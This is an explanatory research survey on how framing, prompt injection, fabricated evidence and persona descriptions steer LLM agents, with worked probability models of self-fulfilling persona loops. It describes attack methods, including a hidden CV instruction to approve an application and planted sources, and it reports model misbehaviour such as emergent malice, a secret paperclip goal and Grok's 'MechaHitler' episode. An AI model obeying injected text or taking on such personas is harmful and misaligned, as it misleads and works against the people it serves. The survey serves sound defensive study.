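# Adversarial framing and self-fulfilling persona descriptions in LLM agents

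## What framing and persona descriptions are, and how they reach an agent

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as searching the web, buying goods, sending messages or running code. Suppose a company asks an agent to choose a supplier of payroll software. The agent searches the web, opens several vendors' pages and recommends a product whose page calls it "the industry-standard solution". That page contains no instructions and no figures that anyone could prove wrong. The phrase may have influenced the choice, or the product may have been the best on offer, and it takes care to tell which.

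Framing is the way someone presents information, through their choice of wording, emphasis, order or named source. It is adversarial when an attacker uses it to move a model towards a conclusion without giving a command. A persona is a consistent character, with traits and values, that a model's outputs express. A persona description is text that describes what a model is like, for example that it is cautious or that it resents its makers. The worry is that a model that takes in such text will start to behave as described.

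### One stream of text

A model's context is everything it is given as input when it produces its next output. In the payroll example, the software around the model starts the context with the system prompt, which contains the developer's or operator's standing instructions, and then adds the user's request. As the agent works, the software also adds retrieved text, which the user did not write and which comes from searches, web pages, document stores or tools. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes and summaries from earlier sessions, and the software copies entries from it into the context when they seem relevant. Early systems held a conversation between one user and one model, but OpenAI points out in *Understanding prompt injections* that conversations in current products may include content from many sources, including the open internet.

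The software joins all this into a single sequence, with markers that label each stretch by its role (system, user, tool). The model predicts the next token, a word or a piece of a word, from the whole sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with a database. Programmers can pass a customer's input to a database separately from the command, so the database never runs the input as a command. A language model offers no such separation. Developers can train it to prioritize real instructions over text in the data that resembles them, or they can mark the data as data. These measures lower the risk, but according to David C, the underlying technology still does not distinguish instructions from data, and there may never be a complete fix.

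The role markers also seem to affect the model less than their designers intended. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built probes that measure how a model internally represents who is speaking. Injected text occupied the same region of the model's representations as the trusted role it imitated, so the model treats a web page passage that sounds like a user as if a user had written it, despite its label. They then inserted forged reasoning that resembled the model's own, and the attack succeeded 60 per cent of the time against leading models. The experiment tested forged roles, so it doesn't establish whether a vendor's page can gain the authority of an independent expert by tone alone, but it makes that more plausible.

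### Commands, falsehoods and slant

Text on a vendor's page can mislead an agent by giving it a command, stating a falsehood, or slanting material that is true or can't be checked.

The best-known case is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text the agent will retrieve, hoping the agent will obey them. In David C's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the application. A payroll vendor could hide a similar line in the code of its web page.

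A vendor could instead invent a certification, or a survey that ranks its product first. *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (2026) tests a method of this kind. A weaker model that is prone to making things up writes false evidence that looks authoritative. The targeted chatbot then repeats the misleading viewpoint when a user asks about that subject. It performs as usual on unrelated tasks, which makes the tampering hard to notice.

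A page can be slanted without saying anything false. It can call a product "the industry-standard solution", a claim nobody can look up, or leave out a competitor's better price. *Attacks by Content* (2025) groups slant with falsehood as data-based attacks, in contrast to instruction-based ones, and lists logical fallacies, omitted details, biased viewpoints and misleading language alongside plain untruth. The paper describes the aim of all of them as getting the agent to believe something false, which fits slant only loosely. In the payroll case, if anything is false, it is the agent's own conclusion that this vendor is the best choice, which the page didn't need to state.

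An attacker can mix accurate material with adversarial claims. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) used a model to write 528 sources to plant among search results, and told it to keep regulatory background, basic statistics and established findings verifiable. Only the core claim about the promoted target was adversarial. Someone who spot-checks such a page will mostly find it accurate.

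A filter that looks for commands can at best catch a planted order, and David C doubts it can do even that reliably, because an attacker can rephrase the order in endless ways. An invented survey or a boast contains no order to catch. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes a similar point about "AI firewalls", which some vendors sell to classify incoming text as malicious or ordinary before the agent sees it. When attacks resemble social engineering, the company writes, detecting them is the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the context that would help.

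A better-informed detector can at least look for falsehoods. In the fabricated-evidence study, gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety classifier, detected 80.5 per cent of cases when given a policy tailored to the attack. That is a respectable figure, but the researchers who wrote the policy had also designed the attack.

Slant is harder to detect than falsehood. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) studies attacks that cause a wrong decision by adding a true statement that the source supports. In one case, the statement is that a program writes to a memory buffer within fixed bounds, which is irrelevant to the actual concern of whether someone can inject HTML through the program. Of the successful attacks that the researchers audited, more than four fifths in medicine and about nine tenths in cybersecurity passed a check for source support and also escaped a judge that tried to pick out the added sentence.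 The judge was the same model that the attacks had fooled, so a different checker might do better. But the medical screen also flagged roughly a quarter of unaltered inputs. A filter for boastful vendors would have the same problem, because honest companies also call their products industry-standard.

Controls on what the agent may do help less here than against data theft. OpenAI reports that most known attempts to make ChatGPT send private information to a third party fail because the model refuses. When the model complies, another safeguard blocks the transmission or asks the user to confirm it. Both safeguards depend on the action looking dangerous, and recommending a payroll vendor doesn't look dangerous because the user asked for it.

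### Two routes for a persona description

A persona description can reach a model through its context, where it takes effect immediately. Usually the operator writes it, without hostile intent, by saying in the system prompt that the model is a patient tutor or a terse assistant. Strangers' descriptions can also enter the context. For example, an agent that searches for news about its own product name will retrieve whatever journalists, critics and pranksters have written about it. A description should stop influencing the model once it leaves the context, but it can return in a later session if the agent has saved it to memory.

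The slower route is through training data. Developers first train a model to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the web (pretraining), and then train it to act as an assistant (post-training). Text published today about how AI systems behave can therefore become training data for a later model. Any resulting effect would reach every user of that model, and deleting the original page would not undo it. However, any one description is a tiny share of the training text, and post-training then pushes the model towards a character the developer chose. The hypothesis that training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly is called self-fulfilling misalignment.

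The two routes need different experiments, and a positive result for one is weak evidence about the other. Anyone with access to a model can test the prompt route by putting a description in the prompt and seeing what changes. To test the training route, researchers have to train models on different bodies of text and compare them, which costs far more and usually means working with smaller models than the ones people use.

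### The "AI Agent Traps" taxonomy

*AI Agent Traps*, a paper that Franklin, Tomašev and three colleagues at Google DeepMind posted on the preprint repository SSRN in March 2026, names both kinds of influence. It defines a trap as content in a web page or other digital resource that someone has engineered to misdirect or exploit a visiting agent, and it sorts traps by their target. Content injection traps, which include commands hidden in a page's code, target the agent's perception. Semantic manipulation traps target its reasoning, cognitive state traps target its memory and learning, and behavioural control traps target its actions. Systemic traps target many agents at once, and human-in-the-loop traps target the person supervising the agent.

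Franklin and colleagues classify slanted wording and persona descriptions as semantic manipulation, which they define as corrupting an agent's reasoning without overt commands. The class also includes "oversight and critic evasion", in which an attacker presents a malicious instruction as educational or as security testing. This does involve a command, and they acknowledge that their categories overlap. They place falsehoods planted in a document store in a separate category, cognitive state traps.

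They call the payroll case "biased phrasing, framing and contextual priming", and their example is the phrase "the industry-standard solution". They explain it statistically. A page full of superlatives presented as neutral description shifts the mix of language in the context, and a model that summarises the context will probably produce text with the same tilt. They did not test this on the example. The paper is a taxonomy and takes its evidence from other people's studies. Some are closely related, such as one which found that the words "more" and "less" pushed models' answers to logically equivalent arithmetic problems in the direction of the word. Others in the same passage examine different effects, such as where the relevant fact appears in a long input or whether a harmful request is written in verse. None of the studies described there presents an agent with rival vendors and varies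 only the promotional wording.

"Persona hyperstition" is the paper's term for a feedback loop in which public descriptions of a model's "personality" enter the model's inputs, the model produces outputs that fit them, and those outputs strengthen the descriptions. The word adapts an older idea about fictions that make themselves real. In the paper's example, people online keep calling a bot RoboStalin because of its writing style. After a web search or retraining, the bot might answer a question about its surname with "Stalin". The paper adds that this was "arguably" at work in July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The summary table lists only retrieval as the way descriptions get back into the model, but the main text also includes training data, which is a slower route. The loop doesn't require an attacker, since fans and journalists could start it by accident,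 so it is an odd entry in a list of deliberately engineered traps.

Press accounts made the paper sound more settled than it is. SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind Researchers Map Web Attacks Against AI Agents* introduced "AI Agent Traps" as the name of a vulnerability, as if the researchers had found a single flaw. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* quoted an X post by Franklin claiming that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. But in the paper, he and his co-authors describe systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as more theoretical, call one of the multi-agent traps "currently more hypothetical", and note that many categories have no standardised benchmark. Even where a proof of concept exists, it shows only that an attack worked under some conditions, not how often it works on agents in ordinary use.

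### How researchers measure an effect

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model does or concludes what the attacker wanted. For commands, this rate is often a good measure of the attack's effect, because an agent that nobody has attacked would almost never do something like email the payroll file to a stranger. Ye and colleagues, for example, report their 60 per cent beside baselines near zero.

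With framing, the attacker wants something the agent might have done anyway. Say that the agent recommends the "industry-standard" product in 55 of 100 trials. The attack success rate is 55 per cent, and by itself it means very little. The missing number comes from a neutral control: the same page, with the same facts in the same place among the search results, but with a flat description where the boast stood. If the agent picks the product in 40 of 100 control trials, the effect of the phrase is

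P(target | framed page) − P(target | neutral page) = 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15,

or 15 percentage points. If it picks the product 55 times there too, the phrase did nothing. For a persona description the control can be a prompt without any description, or better, one with an equally long description of some other character, since extra text of any kind may change a model's answers.

Chance also affects the results, because most models choose their words partly at random. With 100 trials in each condition, the standard error of that 15-point difference is about 7 points, so the difference is barely distinguishable from chance. Counting how many individual answers changed between the two conditions is even riskier. An agent that picks the product 40 per cent of the time will make different choices in 48 per cent of paired runs on the same page (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), and an experimenter could mistake all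 of those differences for an effect of framing.

Published rates also depend on what counts as success. Franklin and colleagues cite WASP, a benchmark for web agents, in which simple injected commands partly took over the agent in up to 86 per cent of scenarios, but attackers reached their full goal much less often. The rates also depend on the user's request. OpenAI describes an email attack on ChatGPT that worked half the time in testing with one prompt, which told the model to read and check every source it could find on the subject. A narrower request might have exposed the model to fewer sources.

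The figures of four fifths and nine tenths from *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* are shares of successful attacks only. The attack overturned the model's answer and passed both checks on about half of all the questions that the model had answered correctly before the attack.

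## Theory: why descriptions can change what a language model does

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text, and much of that behavior survives post-training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, a finished commercial assistant, for a poem about cats but left out the markers that normally label a user's turn. The model produced the closing brackets and metadata of a programmer's notebook file instead of a poem, as if the request were text inside one.

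To continue a text well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is and who is speaking. Suppose a character in a story, David, is described as secretly wanting the job Linda has applied for. If Linda then asks him for a reference, the model will probably write a lukewarm one, even without an instruction to do so, because the description of David makes that continuation more likely. An agent's context is also a text, and the agent is one of its characters. When the agent retrieves a page that describes it as resentful, the model receives a description of the character whose words it will write next.

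The payroll vendor's boast can work similarly by making the context look like a brochure, and brochures usually end by recommending the product.

### The mixture formula

The idea can take the form of a weighted average over characters:

P(output | context) = Σ P(persona | context) × P(output | persona, context), summed over all personas.

The left-hand side is the probability that the model produces a particular output, given its context. P(persona | context) is the probability, given the context, that the next words are a particular character's, and these probabilities add up to 1 across all characters. P(output | persona, context) is the probability that this character would produce that output in this context.

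Suppose there are only two personas, a hostile one that insults the user in half of its replies and an ordinary one that never does. If the context makes the hostile persona 10 per cent likely, the model insults the user in 5 per cent of replies.

In the formula, a request and a description affect different terms. When a user asks for a villain's speech in a play, the most likely persona is still a friendly assistant writing a villain's lines, so the request changes P(output | persona, context). A page that says the assistant itself is a villain changes P(persona | context), so it could affect everything the model does while the page stays in the context, including tasks the page doesn't mention.

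Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, give a continuous version of the formula, in which the hidden variable covers a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals. They also explain why pretraining should produce a mixture over speakers. The training text is unlabelled and comes from many speakers in many states of mind. A model that minimises its prediction error on this text approaches the true distribution of what people write in each context, which is such a mixture. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, divide a model into a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part. They prove, under certain assumptions, that some prompt can bring out the ill-behaved part unless its initial weight is zero.

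Kang and colleagues also raise the main objection to applying the formula to commercial assistants. They argue that post-training, which aims at one consistent voice, makes the personality part of the hidden variable largely independent of the context. A retrieved page would then barely change P(persona | context). Their experiments test how well models imitate human users. Pretrained models predicted human replies about as well as their own, while assistant models predicted human replies much less well than their own. This is good evidence that post-training narrows the voice, but it doesn't show that a description can't change it.

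### Four reports, or one report four times

How far a description should shift the persona depends on where it came from. The following numbers are purely illustrative. A hostile persona has a prior probability of 1 per cent, and each description the agent retrieves is three times likelier to exist if that persona is the true one. Bayes' rule works with odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it isn't. Each independent description multiplies the odds by 3. Four of them give

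(0.01 / 0.99) × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 ≈ 0.82,

which is a probability of 0.82 / 1.82, or 45 per cent. In the two-persona example, the share of insulting replies would rise from 0.5 per cent to about 22 per cent.

Descriptions are independent if, once we know which persona is true, seeing one doesn't change how likely the others are. This might be roughly true of reviews by four people who each tested the agent, but it isn't true of four websites that reprint one reviewer's post. Given the original post, the reprints would probably exist whether or not the reviewer was right, so each multiplies the odds by about 1. The four pages together count as one description, and the probability of the hostile persona rises to only 2.9 per cent.

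A model that gives every copy full weight is therefore easy to mislead. It would reach 45 per cent after one post and 99.8 per cent after ten copies. Copying a post takes little effort, and copies also appear without any attacker whenever a story spreads through the press. To avoid overcounting, the model would have to detect that differently worded pages share an origin, which is often hard for human readers too.

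An ideal reader would also consider whether the author would have written the same description whatever the agent's character. Someone who wants the agent to turn hostile will call it hostile either way, so that description has a likelihood ratio of 1 and deserves no weight. To discount it, a model must keep track of who wrote what, and the role-confusion experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that models do this badly.

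### The role-play account

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the mixture without equations, comparing a dialogue agent to an improvising performer who has not settled on a part. A preamble hidden from the user sketches the character, and the conversation then extends or overwrites the sketch. A user can therefore draw the agent, sometimes by accident, into a part its designers never intended.

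Shanahan and colleagues think an agent's character is a range of possible characters that shrinks as the dialogue rules some out. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, but a language model doesn't pick one at the start. It gives answers consistent with its earlier answers, and when the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the player regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well.

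Within a conversation, the model's own replies become part of its context. One hostile reply, even a chance one, is then evidence that the speaker is hostile, which makes further hostile replies more likely.

The training text determines which roles a model can play. Shanahan and colleagues point out that an AI that turns on humans to save itself is a stock figure of science fiction, and they see a danger that "life will imitate art". An agent that can send email or move money could do real harm even if it is only playing a role. However, Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models straight from pretraining, and said it was unclear how further training would affect their account.

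### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, which makes Claude, extend the account to post-trained assistants. They claim that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. They also claim that post-training refines one of these characters, "the Assistant", and that users mostly interact with it. They call this the persona selection model, and they say the idea isn't new, crediting Shanahan and colleagues among others.

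According to the theory, training the Assistant on a reply to a request should make it more like the sort of character who would give that reply. Researchers who trained models to slip security flaws into code found that the models also began to express a wish to harm people. The theory's explanation is that sabotaging code is evidence of malice. The wider change did not appear when the requests in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because complying is then evidence of helpfulness.

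In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. In another experiment, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with half a sentence about a secret goal, and the model completed it with making paperclips, the standard goal of the runaway machine in discussions of AI risk. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training would encourage that goal, so they think the model took it from text about AI.

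They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains, and they describe several competing views. In one, the underlying model has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask, like a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction. At the other extreme, the model runs the character as an operating system runs a program, and has no goals. In a view between these two, a simple mechanism called a "router" chooses which character appears, and could serve a goal that none of the characters has. For example, a router trained to keep users engaged might keep switching characters until one held the user's attention.

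Some of their evidence doesn't fit a simple version of the theory, because the Assistant's preferences affected text that was supposed to be the user's. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and a harmful one. In one example, the model completed the message with the preferred outcome 88 per cent of the time and the harmful one 1 per cent of the time. The pattern held across many variants, while the pretrained version of the model gave each outcome roughly even odds.

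They also discuss mistakes no human-like character would make, such as a model contradicting itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8. They attribute these mistakes to the model portraying the Assistant badly. This may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any out-of-character behaviour can be explained the same way.

### A Bayesian test with examples in the prompt

Kang and colleagues' objection implies that context should hardly change an assistant's persona. The results in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) count against a strong version of this claim. In-context learning means picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. Bigelow and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to follow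 instructions.

The researchers filled the prompt with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant said whether it agreed with various statements, always answering as a psychopath would. They then gave the model a new statement and measured the probability it assigned to the answer that fitted the persona. That answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so the model could not match the persona by repeating one word. They did the same for Machiavellianism, narcissism and two nihilistic outlooks.

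Their equation is the odds calculation in logarithms, with a discount:

log odds of the persona = b + γ × N^(1−α).

Here b is the log of the prior odds, N is the number of examples, γ is the weight of an example and α is the discount. With α = 0, every example counts in full, as in the 45 per cent calculation. A positive α makes evidence add up more slowly. If α were 0.5, a value invented for illustration, four descriptions would count as two, and the hostile persona in the worked example would reach only 8 per cent. Reaching 45 per cent would take 16 descriptions. The full equation also has a term for activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to the model's internal activity. This term shifts the log odds in proportion to the strength of the vector.

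The equation predicts an S-shaped curve, in which the first examples barely change the answers, a few more change them abruptly, and then the effect levels off. Bigelow and colleagues observed this curve, and the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities on held-out data averaged 0.98. So, at least in small instruction-trained models, examples could still change the persona after post-training.

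The close fit is weaker evidence that the model is really doing Bayesian inference. The researchers estimated four parameters from each model's behaviour, and the held-out data came from the same personas at other steering strengths, so they did not test the equation on a new persona. They included the discount because earlier studies had found that evidence adds up slowly. They also found similar curves when the model learned swapped labels for the tone of financial news, a task without any persona, so the curve seems to be a feature of learning from examples generally.

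The evidence in these prompts was also unusually strong because it looked like the assistant's own earlier answers. A stranger's opinion on a web page is weaker evidence. Bigelow and colleagues didn't compare repeated copies with independent examples, so we can't infer from their discount whether a model would recognize the four reprints as copies.

### Descriptions that make themselves true

A model that gives too much weight to a false rumour about its own character behaves more as the rumour describes, which makes the rumour less false. Believing a false rumour about someone else does not have this effect.

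The sociologist Robert Merton described the human version in his 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. A rumour that a sound bank is about to fail leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make it fail. The philosopher Ian Hacking wrote about the "looping effects" that occur when people are classified. Someone who receives a psychiatric diagnosis may act differently because of it, and experts may then have to revise the diagnosis. The investor George Soros used "reflexivity" for a similar process in markets. A high share price should reflect a company's good prospects, but it also lets the company raise money cheaply, which improves those prospects.

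Hacking's case is the closest to a language model, because the people being described encounter the description. But a model only has to continue the text, whereas a person has to understand the label and react to it, possibly by resisting. Any resistance from a model has to come from its training.

The term "hyperstition" comes from the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of theorists at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, who used it for fictions that make themselves real. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) applies it to AI. Stories about AI enter the training data and help set the roles a model can play, so hopeful stories could do good and dark ones harm. Google DeepMind uses "persona hyperstition" for the narrower case of a particular model's public reputation.

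Shanahan and Singler's evidence is a close reading of two long conversations with Claude 3 Opus. In one, the model wrote a story about an assistant called Charlie who longs to speak freely while its makers watch. Shanahan and Singler trace such imagery to religious texts, science fiction and online communities. Their reading shows where the material probably came from, but not how the model would have behaved without it. They also note that, in the systems they studied, one conversation could affect others only through training weeks or months later.

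Descriptions can influence an agent faster through its memory than through retraining. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that wrote another agent's theory into the memory files it uses to rebuild its identity each time it starts. The theory could then return in later sessions without any retraining.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, supply mathematics for predictions that influence what they predict. Their example is a bank that judges an applicant likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains its model on the results, the new model changes the results again. They call a model *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that its own use produces would give back the same model:

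θ* = the θ that minimises the average error on D(θ*).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and D(θ*) is the data that appear once model θ* is in use.

They illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose, to choose some numbers, that the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time when the forecast is 50 per cent, and that each extra point in the forecast raises the chance of heads by a fifth of a point. A forecast of 70 per cent then produces 74 per cent heads. Raising the forecast to 74 produces 74.8, and repeated revisions settle at 75, where the forecast matches the result. In their notation, the stable point is μ / (1 − ε) above one half, which here is 0.2 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.25.

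The forecast of 75 per cent is exactly right, but the forecast itself caused 5 of those points. We can't tell this from the forecaster's track record. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a predictor can shape outcomes while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. Similarly, even if a description of a chatbot as hostile matches its behaviour perfectly, we can't tell from the match whether the description helped to cause the behaviour.

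Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the data react weakly enough to changes in the model, and if the error function is smooth and curves strongly enough towards a single best answer. Otherwise, it may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is always the opposite of what the model predicts, so retraining flips the prediction between 0 and 1 forever. The proof doesn't cover language models, because their error functions don't have the required shape. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) comes somewhat closer to covering them. It lets the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters, which suits chatbots because the public reacts to what chatbots write.

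Settling down does not guarantee a good result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which the stable model is arbitrarily worse than the best one available. A chatbot could be exactly as hostile as its reputation suggests and still be more hostile than anyone wants.

### A worked loop

A simple loop shows what decides the outcome. Let x be the share of public descriptions of a model that call it hostile, and h the share of its behaviour that is hostile. All the numbers are again illustrative. In each round, which might be a retraining or a refresh of a search index,

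h = 0.01 + 0.5x

next x = 0.02 + g × h.

In the first equation, the model behaves in a hostile way 1 per cent of the time when no descriptions are hostile, and half a percentage point more for each percentage point of descriptions that are. In the second, 2 per cent of descriptions are hostile whatever the model does, because of fiction, pranks and old news. The number g measures how much hostile behaviour increases the share of hostile descriptions. It would be about 1 if people described the model's behaviour in proportion to how often it occurred, but it could well be higher, because people share a chatbot's threats more readily than its routine answers.

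Putting the first equation into the second gives

next x = 0.02 + 0.01g + 0.5g × x,

which stops changing when x = (0.02 + 0.01g) / (1 − 0.5g). This has the same form as the coin's stable point. For g = 0.8, x settles at 0.028 / 0.6, or 4.7 per cent, and the model is hostile about 3 per cent of the time. For g = 1.8, x settles at 0.038 / 0.1, or 38 per cent, and the model is hostile 20 per cent of the time. A little more than doubling g has multiplied the share of hostile descriptions by eight.

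How long extra hostility lasts depends on 0.5g, the fraction of it that returns after each trip round the loop. Suppose a scandal adds 10 points to x in one round. With g = 0.8, 4 of those points come back in the next round, then 1.6, and almost nothing is left after five rounds. With g = 1.8, 9 points come back, then 8.1, and nearly 6 remain after five rounds. The scandal's effect still fades, but so slowly that the small amount of hostile text added in ordinary rounds builds up to 38 per cent.

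Once g reaches 2, each trip around the loop returns at least as much as went in, so the loop sustains itself. With g = 2.4 and x starting at 2 per cent, the calculated share passes 100 per cent in the ninth round. A real share can't exceed 100 per cent, so something outside the equations must stop the rise, such as intervention by a developer.

Developers have little control over g, but they can reduce the 0.5 by filtering training data or by post-training that holds the assistant's character steady. If they halved it to 0.25, the loop with g = 1.8 would settle at 6.9 per cent instead of 38 per cent.

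The assumption that behaviour responds linearly to descriptions is the least realistic part of this model. If the response follows an S-shaped curve, as it did for the examples in Bigelow and colleagues' prompts, the loop can settle at either of two levels, one low and one high. A large enough burst of bad press could then move a language model from the low level to the high one, where it would stay after the coverage ended. This prediction follows from the shape of the curve, and none of the work on personas discussed here tests it.

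### What would count against the theory

Wolf and colleagues note that any language model can be written as some mixture by introducing hidden variables, so the mixture formula can't be wrong on its own. The theory becomes testable with the added claim that each persona governs many behaviours, so that evidence about the persona shifts them together. An agent that reads that it resents its makers should then also behave differently in matters the text doesn't mention, such as how carefully it looks after a user's files. If only the behaviour named in the text changes, imitation is enough to explain it.

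The same hostile passage should also have more effect when it names the agent than when it names another company's product. If both versions have the same effect, the hostile vocabulary is probably causing it. If the model weighs evidence properly, descriptions from independent sources should have more effect than copies of one source. Finding that copies work just as well would not refute the theory, but it would mean the model is as easy to mislead as the worked example suggests.

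A persona description in a system prompt is a poor test of whether description alone changes a model's behavior, because the model may follow it as an instruction. Kang and colleagues note that instruction-trained models are especially sensitive to words they interpret as direct or implicit instructions. A third-person remark in a retrieved page is a better test, provided nothing suggests that anyone wants the agent to act on it.

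*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) recommends testing a persona explanation by intervening on the persona, or by finding an intervention for which rival explanations predict different results. If researchers can find the persona in the model's internal activity, they could suppress it and check whether the description still changes the model's behavior. If so, the persona was not the cause. This may be feasible, because *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks a model's drift away from its assistant character along a single direction in its activity.

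A description that has no effect is harder to interpret. The psychopathology paper warns that a small model may fail to use any description, so researchers should first check that it can use one on a separate task. The S-shaped curve also means that a few descriptions could have no visible effect even if a few more would have a large one. If a capable model passes the check and its behaviour still stays the same under many independent descriptions, that would be evidence against the theory for that model.

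To estimate the loop's strength, researchers would have to measure two effects. Training experiments can address the first, which is how descriptions change a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite one in which more text about malign AI in pretraining produced a worse-behaved assistant. The second is how a model's behaviour changes what people publish about it, which requires data on those publications. If hostile descriptions multiplied while each new model behaved better than the last, post-training would be weakening the first effect faster than publicity strengthened the second, and the loop would matter little in practice.

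## Experiments that change the wording and keep the facts

Comparing an agent's responses to a vendor's boast and a neutral description of the same product separates the effect of framing from that of misinformation, because both versions give the agent the same facts.

Psychologists have long used this design on people. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that people often reverse their choices when someone describes the same options in different words. The experiment is easier to run on language models, since a model can answer thousands of versions of a question without remembering the last one. But researchers can still get it wrong, because a rewritten description often adds new claims, and some of the largest effects in this literature come partly from false statements.

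### Leading questions in four fields

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) turns 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and household robotics into 54,756 questions. In law, a model classifies someone's account of a problem by area of law, or judges whether a piece of evidence counts as hearsay. In finance, it sorts posts from an online forum into categories such as fraud or housing finance, and in medicine, it picks the diagnosis in a published case report. Specialists set the correct answer to each case, and the text of the case never changes.

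In one legal case, a customer wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed, and asks whom to name in the claim. The correct category is "courts". A helpful question asks whether this is a courts question, and a misleading one asks whether it is a consumer question. The yes-or-no questions also have negated forms, so a model that always says yes gets only about half of them right. Kim and colleagues put the slant in the question, in a reason attached to it (such as the customer's dissatisfaction with the shop), or in both.

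One study tested nine open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the models were right 55 to 62 per cent of the time with neutral wording, 70 to 90 per cent with helpful wording and 48 to 62 per cent with misleading wording.

These averages probably understate the effect, because they include questions in which only the attached reason misleads. On those questions the models scored 67 to 85 per cent, well above the neutral baseline. The published templates suggest why a misleading reason didn't lower the scores. In them, the question still names the correct answer and only the reason points to a different one. When the question itself was slanted, Mistral 7B was right 88 per cent of the time with helpful wording and 28 per cent with misleading wording. The figures were 84 and 34 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, and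 67 and 61 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The larger model's score hardly changed with the wording. It also gained less from a helpful hint, as one would expect of a model that agrees less readily.

Kim and colleagues also count how often a model answers every version of a case correctly. On the yes-or-no questions, no model did this for any case. This is a strict measure, because each case has at least 54 versions. A model that was right 98 per cent of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would pass only about a third of the cases. The models tested were right 52 to 61 per cent of the time, little better than always saying yes. Some of the errors must come from trouble with negation, since "This is not a courts question, correct?" is awkward even for a person to answer.

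The robotics cases tested GPT-4.1 mini on instructions in a simulated home. One instruction is to put a candle, its holder and a plant container on the living-room table. The helpful version adds that this is for decoration, and the misleading version adds that it is for clearing the table. On average, the system completed 58 per cent of a task with a helpful phrase and 53 per cent with a misleading one. When the instruction also stated whether the action suited the purpose, the figures were 55 and 49 per cent. But the misleading version of that instruction calls the action inappropriate and then orders it, and a human helper might reasonably stop and ask.

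The models in the text tasks had to answer immediately, in no more than 16 tokens, and none was a closed commercial model. Current agents often reason at length before they act, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether such reasoning would have helped.

### Comparative words, stray numbers and names

Evidence from arithmetic suggests that reasoning only partly protects models from framing. *More or Less Wrong* (2025), which Google DeepMind's taxonomy cites for its account of framing, uses word problems in which a model compares two quantities, so each has one correct answer whatever the phrasing. The models' answers leaned towards "more" or "less" depending on which word the question used. Telling the models to work step by step reduced this bias but didn't remove it.

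A number can similarly influence an answer. In Tversky and Kahneman's demonstration of anchoring, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who saw the higher number gave higher estimates. This experiment may be in a language model's training data, so *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) describes a design that adds questions about other groups of countries and other pairs of numbers with the same 55-point gap.

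In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) gave Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions in which one wrong option matched the anchor. They compared the model's internal score for that option with its score for the correct one, and confirmed that the difference tracked the model's answers. This measure can detect the anchor's influence even when it is too weak to change the answer. They also found that the parts of the network that carry the signal overlapped heavily for high and low anchors, but less reliably between a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version, which suggests that post-training changes how anchoring works inside a model.

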